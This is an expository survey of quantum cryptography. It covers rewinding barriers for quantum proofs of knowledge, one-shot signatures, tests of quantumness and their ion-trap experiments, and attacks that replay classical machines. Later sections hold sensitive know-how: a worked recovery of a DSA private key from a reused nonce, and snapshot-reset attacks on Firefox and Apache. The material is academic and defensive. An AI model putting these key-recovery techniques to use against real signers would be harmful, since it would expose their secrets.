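With C challenges, the search takes on the order of √C rounds, so the attack needs a small challenge set. Grover's algorithm can also fail, and the prover can't start over because it has only one copy of |Ψ⟩. Ambainis and colleagues therefore design the final measurement so that the prover can search again from the state left by a failed search. The prover then convinces the verifier almost every time, but the final measurement destroys the superposition and leaves a single pair.

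### Why a second answer is hard to find

Chiesa and colleagues introduced state repair with an imaginary test. An extractor in this world can perform that test, because the black box distinguishes |Ψ⟩ from every perpendicular state. The extractor can therefore undo the damage from a yes-or-no question. Reading a response does much more damage. If S has k pairs, the state after the measurement has a squared overlap of only 1/k with |Ψ⟩, and restoring |Ψ⟩ takes on the order of k attempts, or √k with a Grover-style search. The attack does not contradict Unruh's theorem because, under strict soundness, S contains at most one pair per challenge, so k is small and the extractor can restore the state.

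The extractor could also search for a second pair from scratch, or try to obtain a second copy of |Ψ⟩ for the same commitment. Ambainis and colleagues proved that these routes are infeasible too. Let X be the set of all possible pairs. To find two pairs in S with constant probability, an algorithm needs on the order of √k or √(|X|/k) queries, whichever is smaller, unless it collects about as many copies as the square root of the number of commitments. In their construction with four challenges and 768-bit responses, each challenge has about 2²⁵⁶ acceptable responses, so finding two pairs takes on the order of 2¹²⁹ queries.

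The proof adds an imaginary register that records which pairs belong to S, and groups the register's states by how many elements of S the algorithm has information about. An algorithm with one copy of |Ψ⟩ starts in the one-element group, and each query can move only a tiny part of the state into the two-element group.

The prover can obtain |Ψ⟩ on its own by using another black box, which prepares a superposition of all commitments, each paired with its own |Ψ⟩. The prover measures the commitment and keeps the matching state. It can repeat this as often as it likes, but it will practically never get the same commitment twice.

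Further black boxes let the other parties use the protocol normally. One returns the witness to anyone who submits two accepting transcripts with the same commitment, so the protocol has special soundness. Another computes responses for an honest prover who enters the witness, and a third gives the simulator random accepting transcripts. The protocol is a proof of knowledge against classical provers, but no efficient extractor can obtain the witness from the quantum prover with more than negligible probability, even with all the black boxes and the prover's final state.

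### Which constructions fail

The attack shows that special soundness alone does not make a sigma protocol a quantum proof of knowledge. The protocol is still a proof. A false statement has no witness, so by special soundness no commitment can have acceptable responses to two challenges, however powerful the prover is.

If special soundness holds only against efficient algorithms, the protocol may not even be an argument. Ambainis and colleagues keep the protocol but change the statement so that it has no valid witness. Pairs of accepting transcripts still exist, but no efficient algorithm can find a pair, so this weaker form of special soundness still holds. The dishonest prover can still produce one accepting transcript, which is enough to convince the verifier of the false statement.

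The same trick breaks a commitment scheme. To commit to a bit, the sender picks a random label y and a random element x of the set for y, and uses one bit of x to mask the message bit. It sends y and the masked bit, and later reveals x to open the commitment. To open the commitment both ways, the sender would need two elements of the same set, which no efficient algorithm can find. But a dishonest sender can prepare the superposition for y and send a random value as the masked bit. Once it learns which message it has to reveal, it searches for an element with the right bit, which half of the elements have.

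The type of seal also matters when a prover seals all its responses in advance. With these commitments, no efficient algorithm can find two acceptable responses to the same challenge, a property called computational strict soundness. The attack still works, because the prover can open each seal to whatever it needs. Unruh's protocols avoid this problem by using seals that are strictly binding or collapse-binding.

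The attack also works against the Fiat–Shamir transformation, because the prover can answer a challenge whether it comes from a verifier or a hash function. Ambainis and colleagues also break Fischlin's construction, even though its classical security proof does not use rewinding. If an acceptable hash must end in ten zero bits, the quantum prover finds a suitable transcript in its superposition in about 25 steps, while a classical prover needs about a thousand attempts. The quantum prover finishes with one transcript for each commitment, and an extractor has no list of queries from which to read a second.

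The table shows what was known in 2014. The attacks are relative to the black boxes, and every entry is secure against classical provers with limited computing power.

| Properties of the sigma protocol | Live protocol | Fiat–Shamir | Fischlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect special soundness, computational strict soundness | Attack on proof of knowledge, but still a proof | Attack on proof of knowledge, soundness open | Attack on proof of knowledge, soundness open |
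| Both properties computational | Attack on soundness | Attack on soundness | Attack on soundness |
| Both properties perfect | Proof of knowledge | Open | Open |

The measure-and-reprogram theorem has since shown that the open Fiat–Shamir cases are secure, provided that the challenge set is large enough. For Fischlin's construction, Sharma and Majenz use the compressed oracle in *Security of the Fischlin Transform in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* to prove that straight-line extraction works against quantum provers. Their theorem is compatible with the 2014 attack only if the theorem requires a property that the counterexample lacks, such as perfect strict soundness, or if its proof fails when the parties have extra black boxes.

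### What an oracle separation shows

This kind of result is called an oracle separation, meaning that it shows two notions differ when all parties can use a specially built black box. Many security proofs, including the rewinding proofs of Watrous and Unruh, relativise, which means they remain valid if every party gets access to an additional black box. No relativising proof can show that every sigma protocol with special soundness is a quantum proof of knowledge, because the proof would also have to hold when the parties have the black box that makes the attack work.

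The separation does not make any protocol in use insecure. Ambainis and colleagues stress that even a version without black boxes would rule out only a general theorem about all sigma protocols. They see some evidence against a non-relativising proof of such a theorem, because the known non-relativising techniques, such as Barak's from 2001, tend to need specially designed and more complicated protocols.

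For the separation to be meaningful, the black boxes also have to be reversible, because a quantum computer can run any unitary circuit backwards. Ambainis and colleagues therefore made each black box its own inverse. If the black boxes were irreversible, extractors could not run provers backwards, and the result would not apply to real quantum computers.

They also suggested replacing the black boxes with computational assumptions. Aaronson and Christiano had already proposed a way to obfuscate the reflection about |Ψ⟩ when S is a linear code, meaning the bitwise sum of any two strings in S is also in S. But nobody had a candidate for the other black boxes.

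### The earlier impossibility for Fiat–Shamir

Dagdelen, Fischlin and Gagliardoni (2013), in *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World*, had reached a different kind of negative result. They ruled out a large class of extractors for Fiat–Shamir proofs built from identification schemes that are secure against active quantum attackers and whose first message does not depend on the witness. The main obstacle is that the prover can query the random oracle in superposition, so the extractor can neither read the real query nor substitute an answer of its choice.

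Dagdelen and colleagues let the extractor rewind only in a restricted sense. As Ambainis and colleagues explain, the extractor may restart the prover from the beginning with the same classical random bits, which does not return a quantum prover to the same state. It may not replace the prover's measurements with unitary steps and then run the prover backwards, as the methods of Watrous and Unruh do. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to extractors that use quantum rewinding. It also does not apply to those that measure a query.

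Dagdelen and colleagues also proved that a variant of Fiat–Shamir is secure for signatures. The variant requires sigma protocols with "oblivious commitments", which is a much stronger assumption. Ambainis and colleagues point out that such protocols give non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs on their own if the parties share a random string.

### One-shot signatures

Honest parties can also use the pick-one trick. In 2020, Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one-shot signatures, which let a signer sign only one message of its choice. Anyone can generate a key pair from public parameters. The public key, messages and signatures are ordinary strings, but the signing key is a quantum state, and signing destroys it. No efficient party can produce valid signatures on two different messages for the same public key, even if it generated the key pair itself. A classical signing key can't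 provide this guarantee, because the signer could copy the key.

One application is quantum money that people can send in classical messages. Bob generates a one-shot key pair and sends Alice the public key. Alice's banknote is itself a signing key, and she uses it to sign Bob's public key, which destroys the banknote. Bob now holds an unused signing key and a chain of signatures that leads back to the mint, and he can pass the money on in the same way.

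To build one-shot signatures, it is enough to have a hash function that is collision-resistant but not collapsing, so that a quantum party can detect when someone measures a superposition of inputs with the same output. Shmueli and Zhandry outline the construction for one-bit messages:

1. To generate a key pair, the signer prepares an equal superposition of all inputs, computes the hash and measures only the output y. The public key is y, and the signing key is the remaining superposition of inputs that hash to y.
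2. A signature on the bit b is an input that begins with b and hashes to y. Anyone can check it by computing the hash.
3. To sign b, the signer measures the first bit of its superposition. If the result is b, it measures the rest and has a signature.
4. If the result is the other bit, the signer uses its ability to detect measurements to bring the missing half of the superposition back, and then repeats step 3.

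Step 4 uses the same test as the cheating sender in Dall'Agnol and Spooner's proof. If the test is exact and half of the inputs begin with 0 and half with 1, each new measurement of the first bit gives b with probability 1/2, so the signer needs two measurements on average. With a weaker test, the signer needs many copies of the scheme. Two signatures on different bits would be a collision, so nobody can produce both.

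### The flawed proof of 2020

A public test for the superposition must not help anyone find collisions. The separation by Ambainis and colleagues already gave one-shot signatures, but its black boxes carry out general quantum operations, and nobody knew how to replace these with real programs. Amos and colleagues wanted black boxes that compute ordinary functions, even though users may query them in superposition, so that the functions could be written as programs and obfuscated.

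The construction uses a hash function for which the inputs with a given output form a coset, which is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed string. For example, {0000, 0101, 1000, 1101} is a subspace, and adding 0011 bitwise gives the coset {0011, 0110, 1011, 1110}. If the signer holds an equal superposition of this coset, applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit and measures, it gets only strings that share an even number of 1s with each element of the subspace. These strings, 0000, 0010, 0101 and 0111, form the dual of the subspace. The black box for the test only needs to check whether a string is in the dual. If someone has already measured the register, it holds a single string, and the gates produce all 16 strings with equal probability, so the signer passes with probability 1/4. For a subspace with 2¹²⁸ elements, that probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸.

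Amos and colleagues had to divide all possible inputs into non-overlapping cosets of different subspaces, because a quantum algorithm could find the structure shared by cosets of a single subspace. The cosets are therefore closely related to one another, and the dual reveals more about them. In 2023, a flaw was found in the proof that the hash function is collision-resistant, and the proof has been retracted. Nobody has found an attack on the scheme itself.

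Shmueli and Zhandry think the old proof's method cannot be repaired. It belongs to a family of techniques that give only weak bounds when a short piece of evidence settles the question, as two colliding inputs do. Strictly speaking, this limitation applies to telling a function with collisions from one without any, and a direct proof that collisions are hard to find might avoid it. But they see no sign that the 2020 method does.

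### The separations of 2025

Shmueli and Zhandry avoid the problem of dividing the input space by giving each output its own coset in a separate space. Their construction starts from a random permutation Π of n-bit strings. The hash H(x) consists of the first r bits of Π(x), and the remaining n − r bits, written as a vector w, identify x among the inputs with the same hash. For every output y, they choose a random matrix A_y and a random vector b_y, and map x to the point A_y·w + b_y. Three black boxes are available to everyone:

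- P takes x and returns y = H(x) together with the point for x.
- The inverse of P takes y and a point and returns x, or an error if the point is not in the coset for y.
- D takes y and a vector and reports whether the vector belongs to the dual for y.

To test a superposition of inputs, the signer uses P to compute the points and the inverse of P to erase the inputs. It then applies the Hadamard gates and queries D. Without the erasure, the inputs would remain entangled with the points, and the gates would produce random strings.

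Shmueli and Zhandry prove collision resistance by removing parts of the black boxes one at a time until finding a collision is no easier than in a random function that sends exactly two inputs to each output. Earlier work had shown that finding a collision in such a function takes too many queries even for a quantum computer. Their result is unconditional because it limits only the number of queries, not the attacker's computing power.

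They then replaced the black boxes with real programs, assuming that learning with errors is hard and that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This obfuscation guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that compute the same function. The program also needs a pseudorandom permutation, which has a short description but looks random, and nobody had managed to obfuscate one with a security proof. Shmueli and Zhandry therefore developed permutations whose keys they can modify to apply a further permutation to the output without revealing the change.

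This gave the first commitment schemes that are binding in the classical sense but not collapse-binding, without black boxes. The protocol that Dall'Agnol and Spooner analysed is insecure against quantum attackers when it uses such a scheme. The gap between the two definitions therefore exists outside the artificial black-box setting of 2014, if the assumptions about obfuscation and lattices hold.

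### Smaller keys and simpler signing

A signature scheme built from a general non-collapsing hash function needs a large signing key because the signer signs one bit at a time and needs many copies for each bit. Huang and Vaikuntanathan estimate that this key takes on the order of λ⁴ qubits, where λ is the security level in bits. Their scheme needs on the order of λ² qubits. Ignoring constant factors, the key shrinks from about 270 million qubits to about 16,000 at a security level of 128 bits. In their scheme, the signature is a point in the coset instead of an input to the hash function, so the signer can find one for its message by a direct Grover-style search that never fails.

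Huang and Vaikuntanathan also closed a small gap in the original argument. Shmueli and Zhandry had shown how to detect a measurement of the whole input, but the general reduction needs to detect a measurement of only part of it. Huang and Vaikuntanathan showed that the same test detects a measurement of the first bit often enough.

In *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) reduced the key further, to a number of qubits proportional to λ when black boxes are available. One coset state is enough to sign a whole message. Measuring 128 bits at once until they all match would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. In a simple version of their method, the signer fixes the bits one at a time, in order, with two attempts per bit on average. After a wrong result, it goes back only to the state in which the earlier bits are correct. This requires additional black boxes for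 the smaller cosets, and therefore a new security proof. The final version corrects the wrong bits in parallel.

*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) gives an explicit signing procedure for coset states that measures one qubit at a time and reverses signs depending on the results. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* gives a more general method, a compiler that turns a signing program into one that works only once per serial number.

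### How much of the barrier is one of principle

A one-shot signer behaves like a prover in a sigma protocol. Its commitment is the public key, the challenge is a message and the response is a signature. It can answer any challenge, but an extractor that obtained answers to two different challenges would break the signature scheme. The scheme is secure against every efficient quantum algorithm, so an efficient extractor can't obtain both answers even if it has the signer's complete program and quantum state. This limit is stricter than the one on constant-round zero knowledge, which a simulator can avoid by using the verifier's program.

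To that extent, no method of rewinding can get two answers from every efficient quantum prover, even in principle. Without black boxes, this conclusion depends on the assumptions behind one-shot signatures, and Shmueli and Zhandry leave open whether such signatures are possible without obfuscation. If the assumptions are false, the unconditional result still rules out all relativising proofs.

Much of what looked like the same barrier in 2014 was a limit of the proof techniques of the time. Ambainis and colleagues listed the zero-knowledge property of the graph non-isomorphism protocol as an open problem, and Lombardi and colleagues later proved it. State repair has extended extraction to all collapsing sigma protocols, with or without strict soundness. The graph isomorphism protocol is still an open case for graphs with symmetries, because neither the separation nor the general extraction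 theorems apply to it.

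## Tests that only a machine that cannot be rewound can pass

A quantum prover that can answer either of two questions, but not both, defeats many extractors. A verifier can also use this behaviour as evidence that a device is quantum. In a proof of quantumness, a classical verifier checks that an untrusted device can do something that no efficient classical machine can.

The simplest such test is to send the device a large number and ask for its factors, but factoring it takes a much larger quantum computer than near-term experiments can offer. In other experiments, a quantum device draws samples that are hard to produce classically, but the known ways of checking them take exponential time. *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that a classical verifier can check quickly. Its security proof works by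 rewinding a classical device.

### The protocol

The test uses a function f that sends exactly two inputs to each output. Such a pair of inputs is called a claw. Nobody can efficiently find a claw without a secret, the trapdoor, which makes it easy to compute both inputs from their output. One round has five steps:

1. Key: the verifier generates f together with its trapdoor and sends f to the device.
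2. Commitment: the device computes f on an equal superposition of all inputs, measures only the output y and sends it. Its register is now in the state (|x₀⟩ + |x₁⟩)/√2, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs that give y.
3. Challenge: the verifier tosses a coin and asks for either a preimage or an equation.
4. Response: for a preimage, the device measures its register and sends the result, which is x₀ or x₁. For an equation, it first applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, then measures and sends the resulting string d.
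5. Check: the verifier accepts a preimage x if f(x) = y. To check an equation, it computes x₀ and x₁ with the trapdoor and accepts if d has a 1 in an even number of the positions where they differ.

For example, suppose the claw is 0110 and 1101, which differ in the first, third and fourth positions. The string 1010 passes because it has two 1s in those positions, and 0010 fails because it has one. A device that holds the superposition never gets 0010, because the amplitudes for that outcome from the two halves of the state cancel.

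Brakerski and colleagues build f from learning with errors. The key is a random matrix A and a vector u = As + e, where s is a secret list of 0s and 1s and e is a small error. An input is a bit followed by a list of numbers x. If the bit is 0, the output is Ax plus fresh noise, and if it is 1, the output is Ax + u plus fresh noise. The fresh noise is much larger than e and hides it. The input (0, x₀) therefore gives the same outputs as (1, x₁), where x₁ = x₀ − s, and anyone who finds a claw learns s.

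### Why a preimage and an equation are hard to hold together

A device that can find claws would pass the test, but the security proof needs more than the difficulty of finding them. It needs a stronger property that Brakerski and colleagues call the adaptive hardcore bit. No efficient algorithm can produce a valid preimage, choose an equation, and tell whether that equation is correct noticeably better than by guessing.

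To see why, suppose an algorithm holds x₀ and one of the numbers in x₀ is 6. The corresponding number in x₁ is 6 if the secret bit is 0 and 5 if it is 1. In binary, 6 is 110 and 5 is 101, so the two inputs differ here in two known places if the secret bit is 1 and not at all if it is 0. The same is true of every other number in the list. Whether d is correct therefore depends only on whether a particular selection of the secret bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The verifier rejects the rare strings for which this selection is empty, such as the string of all 0s.

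Brakerski and colleagues then replace A with a matrix that loses most of the information about s. If learning with errors is hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the replacement. Given the key made with the new matrix, the parity of any non-empty selection of secret bits is almost exactly as uncertain as a coin toss, even if the algorithm chooses the selection after seeing the key.

### The rewinding argument

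Now suppose that a classical device takes the test. Someone could use it to attack the function as follows:

1. Run the device until it sends y, and save its state.
2. Ask for a preimage and record the answer x.
3. Restore the saved state, ask for an equation and record the answer d.
4. If f(x) = y, output x and d together and claim that d is a correct equation.

Let a be the probability that the device gives a valid preimage from the saved state, and b the probability that it gives a correct equation. The attack outputs a valid preimage with a correct equation with probability ab, and a valid preimage with an incorrect one with probability a(1−b). By the adaptive hardcore bit property, the first probability can exceed the second only negligibly, on average over keys and commitments. The difference is a(2b−1). Since a and b are at most 1, the product 2(1−a)(1−b) is never negative, and multiplying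 it out gives

a + 2b − 2 ≤ a(2b−1).

Taking the average of both sides over keys and commitments gives a limit on the device's pass rates, p_pre for preimages and p_eq for equations:

p_pre + 2p_eq ≤ 2,

apart from a negligible amount. Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, derived the same limit by a different calculation. The argument needs learning with errors to be hard only for classical computers.

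### Success rates

An ideal quantum device passes either test with near certainty, so its sum is close to 3. A classical device can reach the limit of 2 by choosing an input x first and sending y = f(x). It can then always produce a preimage, but it can only guess d, and it is right half the time. If the verifier picks the test by tossing a coin, this device passes three rounds in four on average, and the limit implies that no efficient classical device does better.

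The verifier can repeat the test with a fresh key each time. A classical device passes 49 rounds in a row with probability below one in a million. A real quantum device makes errors, so the verifier can count the rounds it passes instead of requiring it to pass them all. In 1,000 rounds, the best classical device passes about 750, with a standard deviation of 14, while a quantum device with an 85 percent pass rate would pass about 850.

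### Where the argument fails for a quantum device

Measuring a preimage leaves only x₀ or only x₁ in the register. The Hadamard gates then produce a uniformly random d, which gives a correct equation half the time, so this does no better than the classical guesser. Asking for the equation first is worse. The register then holds only d, and undoing the Hadamard gates gives a superposition of all inputs with amplitudes of equal size. Measuring it gives a random input, which almost never maps to y.

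Lim and Ma (2026), in *On the Construction of Trapdoor Claw-Free Functions with Certifiable Key*, describe a second kind of key, in which u is completely random and f is injective. No efficient party without the trapdoor can tell the two kinds of key apart. By Unruh's argument for lossy functions, the device therefore cannot detect a measurement of its register with either kind of key, even if the measurement destroys its superposition.

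The function is collapsing for everyone except the verifier, who can use the trapdoor to see that the equations have become unreliable. The extraction theorems for collapsing protocols assume that the verifier sends only random strings, so they do not apply to this test, where the verifier's first message hides the secret that determines which equations pass.

### Certified randomness

The same reasoning lets the verifier obtain random numbers from a device it doesn't trust. If a device's preimage were fixed in advance, someone could read it without disturbing the device, then ask for an equation and get both answers. An efficient device that reliably gives correct equations must therefore choose between x₀ and x₁ almost at random. Brakerski and colleagues prove this by using Jordan's lemma to show that the measurements for the two questions must be at an angle close to 45 degrees in almost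 every plane.

In the protocol for generating random numbers, the verifier asks for preimages in most rounds and inserts a few equation tests at random places. It changes the key after each equation test. Otherwise, a device could reuse one y and one preimage in every round, guess a single equation, and pass half the time without producing any randomness. If the device cannot break the cryptographic assumption while the protocol runs, the numbers are random even to someone with unlimited computing power who shares entanglement with the device.

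### Experiments

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on a quantum computer made of a chain of 15 trapped ytterbium ions, using up to 11 qubits and 145 gates. The device has to measure y in the middle of the computation, and the light scattered by the measured ions would normally destroy the state of their neighbours. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the chain by varying the trap voltages, moved the two parts about half a millimetre apart, measured one part and rejoined them.

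The tests used four small instances of learning with errors, each with four equations in two unknowns modulo 4. The table compares the equation pass rate with the highest rate that the classical limit allows at the same preimage pass rate.

| Instance | Preimage test passed | Equation test passed | Classical limit for the equation test | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 71.0% | 62.2% | 18.6σ |
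| 1 | 60.1% | 73.7% | 70.0% | 6.2σ |
| 2 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 64.0% | 15.0σ |
| 3 | 74.0% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 16.2σ |

All four results exceed the limit, although none of the average pass rates reaches the three in four that a classical device can achieve. The weighted sum still distinguishes the device from a classical one, because a classical device can produce better equations only by returning fewer correct preimages. When Zhu and colleagues postponed all measurements to the end, the device passed the equation test 77 to 88 percent of the time. Moving the ions mainly disturbs the relative sign of the two halves of the superposition, which affects the equations but not the preimages.

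Their second protocol uses f(x) = x² modulo N, for which finding a claw is as hard as factoring N. This function has no adaptive hardcore bit, so the equation test takes an extra round:

1. The verifier picks a random subset of the register's qubits, and the device stores the parity of that subset in an extra qubit.
2. The device measures everything except the extra qubit after applying Hadamard gates, and reports the result.
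3. The verifier names one of two directions in which to measure the extra qubit, and accepts the more likely outcome.

An ideal quantum device passes this test about 85 percent of the time, and a classical device that always passes the preimage test can pass it at most 75 percent of the time. In general, the classical limit is p_pre + 4p_eq ≤ 4. With N = 8, the device passed 95.2 percent of the preimage tests and 77.7 percent of the others, which gives 4.06. It also exceeded the limit for N = 15 and 16, but the only runs attempted at those sizes left all measurements to the end. For N = 21 it reached only 3.66. Zhu and colleagues discarded runs in which the measured output was one that f can't produce, including more than half of the runs for N = 8. They argue that this does not weaken the test, as long as enough runs remain.

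None of these instances is hard for a classical computer. The secret s had two bits, so four guesses are enough to find it, and an ordinary laptop can simulate 11 qubits. The limits on classical provers hold only when the problem is too large for them to solve. The ion trap's control system also acted as the verifier, and Zhu and colleagues had programmed the verifier's choices into it before each run. The experiments therefore showed that a quantum device can carry out the protocol and exceed the classical limit, but they did not demonstrate an advantage over classical computers.

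They estimate that the factoring version needs about 1,600 qubits for such an advantage, based on the 795-bit number that Boudot and colleagues factored in 2020 using about 1,000 core-years of computation. At the key sizes recommended for cryptography, the estimate rises to about 4,100 qubits, or 2,049 with a much longer computation. Brakerski and colleagues had estimated that about 2,000 qubits would be enough for the lattice version at a security level of 50 bits. Zhu and colleagues expect the length of the computation to be the main difficulty on near-term devices.

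*Experimental Implementation of an Efficient Test of Quantumness* (2022) reports running a non-interactive test, which avoids measurements in the middle of the computation, on an ion-trap computer. A hash function replaces the verifier's question, since the device has to include the hashes of both preimages in its equation. A quantum device can do this in superposition, but a classical device would have to hash each preimage separately. A list of its hash queries would then contain both preimages, which form a claw, so the security proof needs no rewinding.

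A related eight-qubit experiment, *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022), tested a protocol in which a classical verifier checks the result of a quantum computation. The device first commits to an answer by reporting the outcomes for four qubits. The verifier then chooses at random which of two measurements the device must make on the others.

### What the test implies for classical programs

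The rewinding argument requires only that someone could save a device's state and run it twice, even if nobody ever does. It therefore applies to any classical program, however it works, including an AI system whose weights and context are ordinary data. Such a system passes at most about three rounds in four, however capable it is, unless it can break the learning-with-errors assumption. Taking random numbers from a physical source does not help, because the saved state can include them.

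An AI system that forwards the questions to a quantum computer would pass, so the result applies to everything that helps produce the answers. A classical computer could also pass by simulating the qubits. Its record of the simulated state would be ordinary data, so rewinding it would give both a preimage and a correct equation. This does not contradict the argument, which covers only efficient devices. A direct simulation of 1,600 qubits has to store 2¹⁶⁰⁰ amplitudes.

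Shmueli and Zhandry build such a test, a proof of quantumness, without relying on lattices. They use their obfuscated permutations and assume indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions that are secure against classical attackers.

### Protecting the quantum device from the verifier

A dishonest verifier could use the test to make a quantum computer solve problems for it. In the factoring test, it could send a number from someone else's public key, and the device would return the factors. Nobody knows of such an attack on the lattice-based test, but the original security proof does not rule one out. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness*, Phan, Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore require that the verifier learn nothing except that the device is quantum. Formally, a classical simulator must be able to reproduce the conversation.

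They achieve this by having the verifier prove, in zero knowledge, that it already knows the secret behind its key. The device checks this proof before answering. In the lattice-based test, the simulator extracts s from the verifier's proof, picks a random input x and sends y = f(x). It can then answer either question, because it already has x and can use s to find the other half of the claw, which lets it compute a correct equation. A classical party that knows s can therefore pass the test, but a cheating device cannot learn s from the verifier's proof.

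In this construction, the prover and verifier swap roles for the additional proof. Phan and colleagues' extractor gets the secret using a trapdoor in a public string that both parties use. Lim and Ma also allow extractors that rewind the verifier. A classical extractor is enough for this because the verifier is a classical machine.

Lim and Ma extend the method to the factoring-based function that Zhu and colleagues used and to another based on the Diffie–Hellman problem, which is related to discrete logarithms. For the factoring-based function, the verifier proves that it knows two different primes that multiply to N and each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

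The method fails for protocols that must hide which kind of key the verifier has sent. Mahadev's 2018 protocol for checking quantum computations, for example, uses keys for both two-to-one and injective functions, and its security depends on the device being unable to tell which kind it has received. A valid proof can exist only for a two-to-one key, so attaching one would reveal the key's type.

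## Which parts of an AI system can be saved, copied and replayed

The security proof for the test of quantumness rewinds a classical device only as a thought experiment. Real classical machines have often run twice from the same state, usually by accident, and some have leaked secrets as a result.

### Signatures that reuse a random number

The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) works with numbers like those in Schnorr's protocol. The signer has a secret key x and draws a new random number k, called a nonce, for every message. If h is the hash of the message, the signature consists of r, which is gᵏ modulo p and then modulo q, and

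s = (h + xr)/k (modulo q).

If the signer uses the same k for two messages with hashes h and h′, both signatures contain the same r, and anyone who sees them can compute

k = (h − h′)/(s − s′) and x = (sk − h)/r.

For example, let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, and suppose the signer has the key 7 and uses the nonce 3 twice. Then r is 8, and messages with hashes 5 and 9 get s = 2 and s′ = 7. Working modulo 11, an onlooker computes the nonce as (9 − 5)/(7 − 2) = 4/5 = 3, and then the key as (2·3 − 5)/8 = 7.

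This is the same calculation that gives the witness in Schnorr's protocol. Here r is the commitment, the hash is the challenge and s is the response. Nobody has to rewind the signer, because it has already answered two challenges to the same commitment. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) points out that a single signature is enough to recover the key if the signer reveals the nonce.

In December 2010, Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* reported that a group called fail0verflow claimed to have recovered the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. The group said Sony had failed to generate random numbers. It had explained its method but not yet proved its success.

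Signers still reuse nonces. In *Chain Reactions*, Madhwal, Seoev and colleagues (2026) found reused nonces on the Polygon blockchain among traders who must submit bids within a fraction of a second. In some cases, different wallets used the same nonce. Each signature gives one linear equation. If two wallets each sign with the same two nonces, their four signatures give four equations in four unknowns (the two nonces and the two keys), which are usually enough to find both keys.

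### Virtual machines restarted from a snapshot

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. A full snapshot copies its entire state, including active memory, and anyone with the snapshot can start the machine from that point as often as they like. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed that repeatedly starting from the same snapshot can expose secrets in widely used software.

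They first tested web browsers, which some people run in a virtual machine and reset regularly to remove malware. At the time, browsers usually set up an encrypted connection by sending the server a random secret, from which both sides derived their keys. In all three trials, restarting the virtual machine twice from one snapshot led Firefox to send the same secret to two different servers. Either server could therefore have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. Moving the mouse enough to cause 100 events prevented this, because Firefox then added new randomness.

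They also attacked the Apache web server, which signed part of each new connection with DSA. Before handling a connection, Apache refreshed its random number generator with the time in seconds, the process number and some memory contents. All three could be the same after two restarts. The client adds its own number to the signed message, so two such connections produce signatures on different messages with the same nonce.

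Ristenpart and Yilek's attack script tried to connect ten times a second and relied on the server taking the same time to start after each reset. They ran five trials in each setting and counted how many of the ten possible pairs of trials shared a DSA nonce. Restarting the physical computer before each trial made the timing less regular in VMware but not in VirtualBox.

| Virtual machine software | Pairs sharing a nonce, physical computer restarted once | Pairs sharing a nonce, physical computer restarted before every trial |
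|---|---|---|
| VMware, clock not synchronised | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VMware, clock synchronised | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| VirtualBox, clock synchronised | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Synchronising the clock often failed to stop the attack because the server began answering before the clock was corrected. Taking fresh randomness from the operating system does not always stop it either, because the snapshot includes the operating system's random number generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which Linux produced the same bits each time it resumed from one snapshot.

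Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a safeguard they call hedging. The signer computes its nonce by hashing the random bits together with the message and the key. A reset server that signs a different message then uses a different nonce, even if the random bits repeat. Hedging made signing with a 1,024-bit DSA key about 8 percent slower and did not noticeably change the time needed to open a connection.

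### Resettable zero knowledge

Ten years earlier, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues had used a similar idea to protect provers in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (2000). They were concerned about smart cards, many of which an attacker can reset by cutting the power. In their definition, the prover draws its random bits once. The verifier may then start any number of copies with those same bits and interact with them in any order, choosing its messages to one copy based on another's replies. The protocol is resettable zero-knowledge if a simulator without the witness can still produce what the verifier sees.

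All the zero-knowledge protocols known at the time failed this test. In the three-colouring protocol, a prover with fixed random bits seals the same colouring every time, so the verifier can ask about a different edge in each run until it has the colour of every vertex.

The remedy builds on Goldreich and Kahan's protocol, in which the verifier seals its whole challenge before the prover's first message. Here the challenge is the list of edges the verifier will ask about. The prover now applies a pseudorandom function to this sealed list and uses the result as its random bits. The function's outputs look random to anyone without its secret key.

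A verifier that resets the prover and sends the same sealed list gets the same conversation again. If it sends a different list, the prover uses new random bits, and the verifier can't combine the answers with the earlier ones. The only other thing the verifier can do is refuse to open its list. Because of this, Canetti and colleagues could prove only a weaker property for the protocol, that the verifier cannot tell which of several possible witnesses the prover is using. They then used the protocol as part of a longer one that is resettable zero-knowledge for all of NP, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

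A prover that is safe against resets cannot give a proof of knowledge in the standard sense, except for problems that are easy anyway, because the standard extractor can only run and rewind the prover, and a verifier that controls the resets can do the same. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, avoided this by also giving the extractor the prover's program. In their protocol, the verifier states its sealed questions and proves in zero knowledge that they match the seals, instead of opening them. An extractor with the prover's program can simulate that proof and so ask questions other than the ones it sealed, but a verifier that can only reset the prover cannot.

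### Resettable soundness

Resets can also work against the verifier. Suppose a prover in the graph isomorphism protocol has no witness but can reset a verifier whose random bits stay the same. Like the protocol's simulator, the prover can guess the verifier's bit and reset the verifier after a wrong guess. The verifier then sends the same bit as before, so the prover can pass twenty rounds with at most twenty resets.

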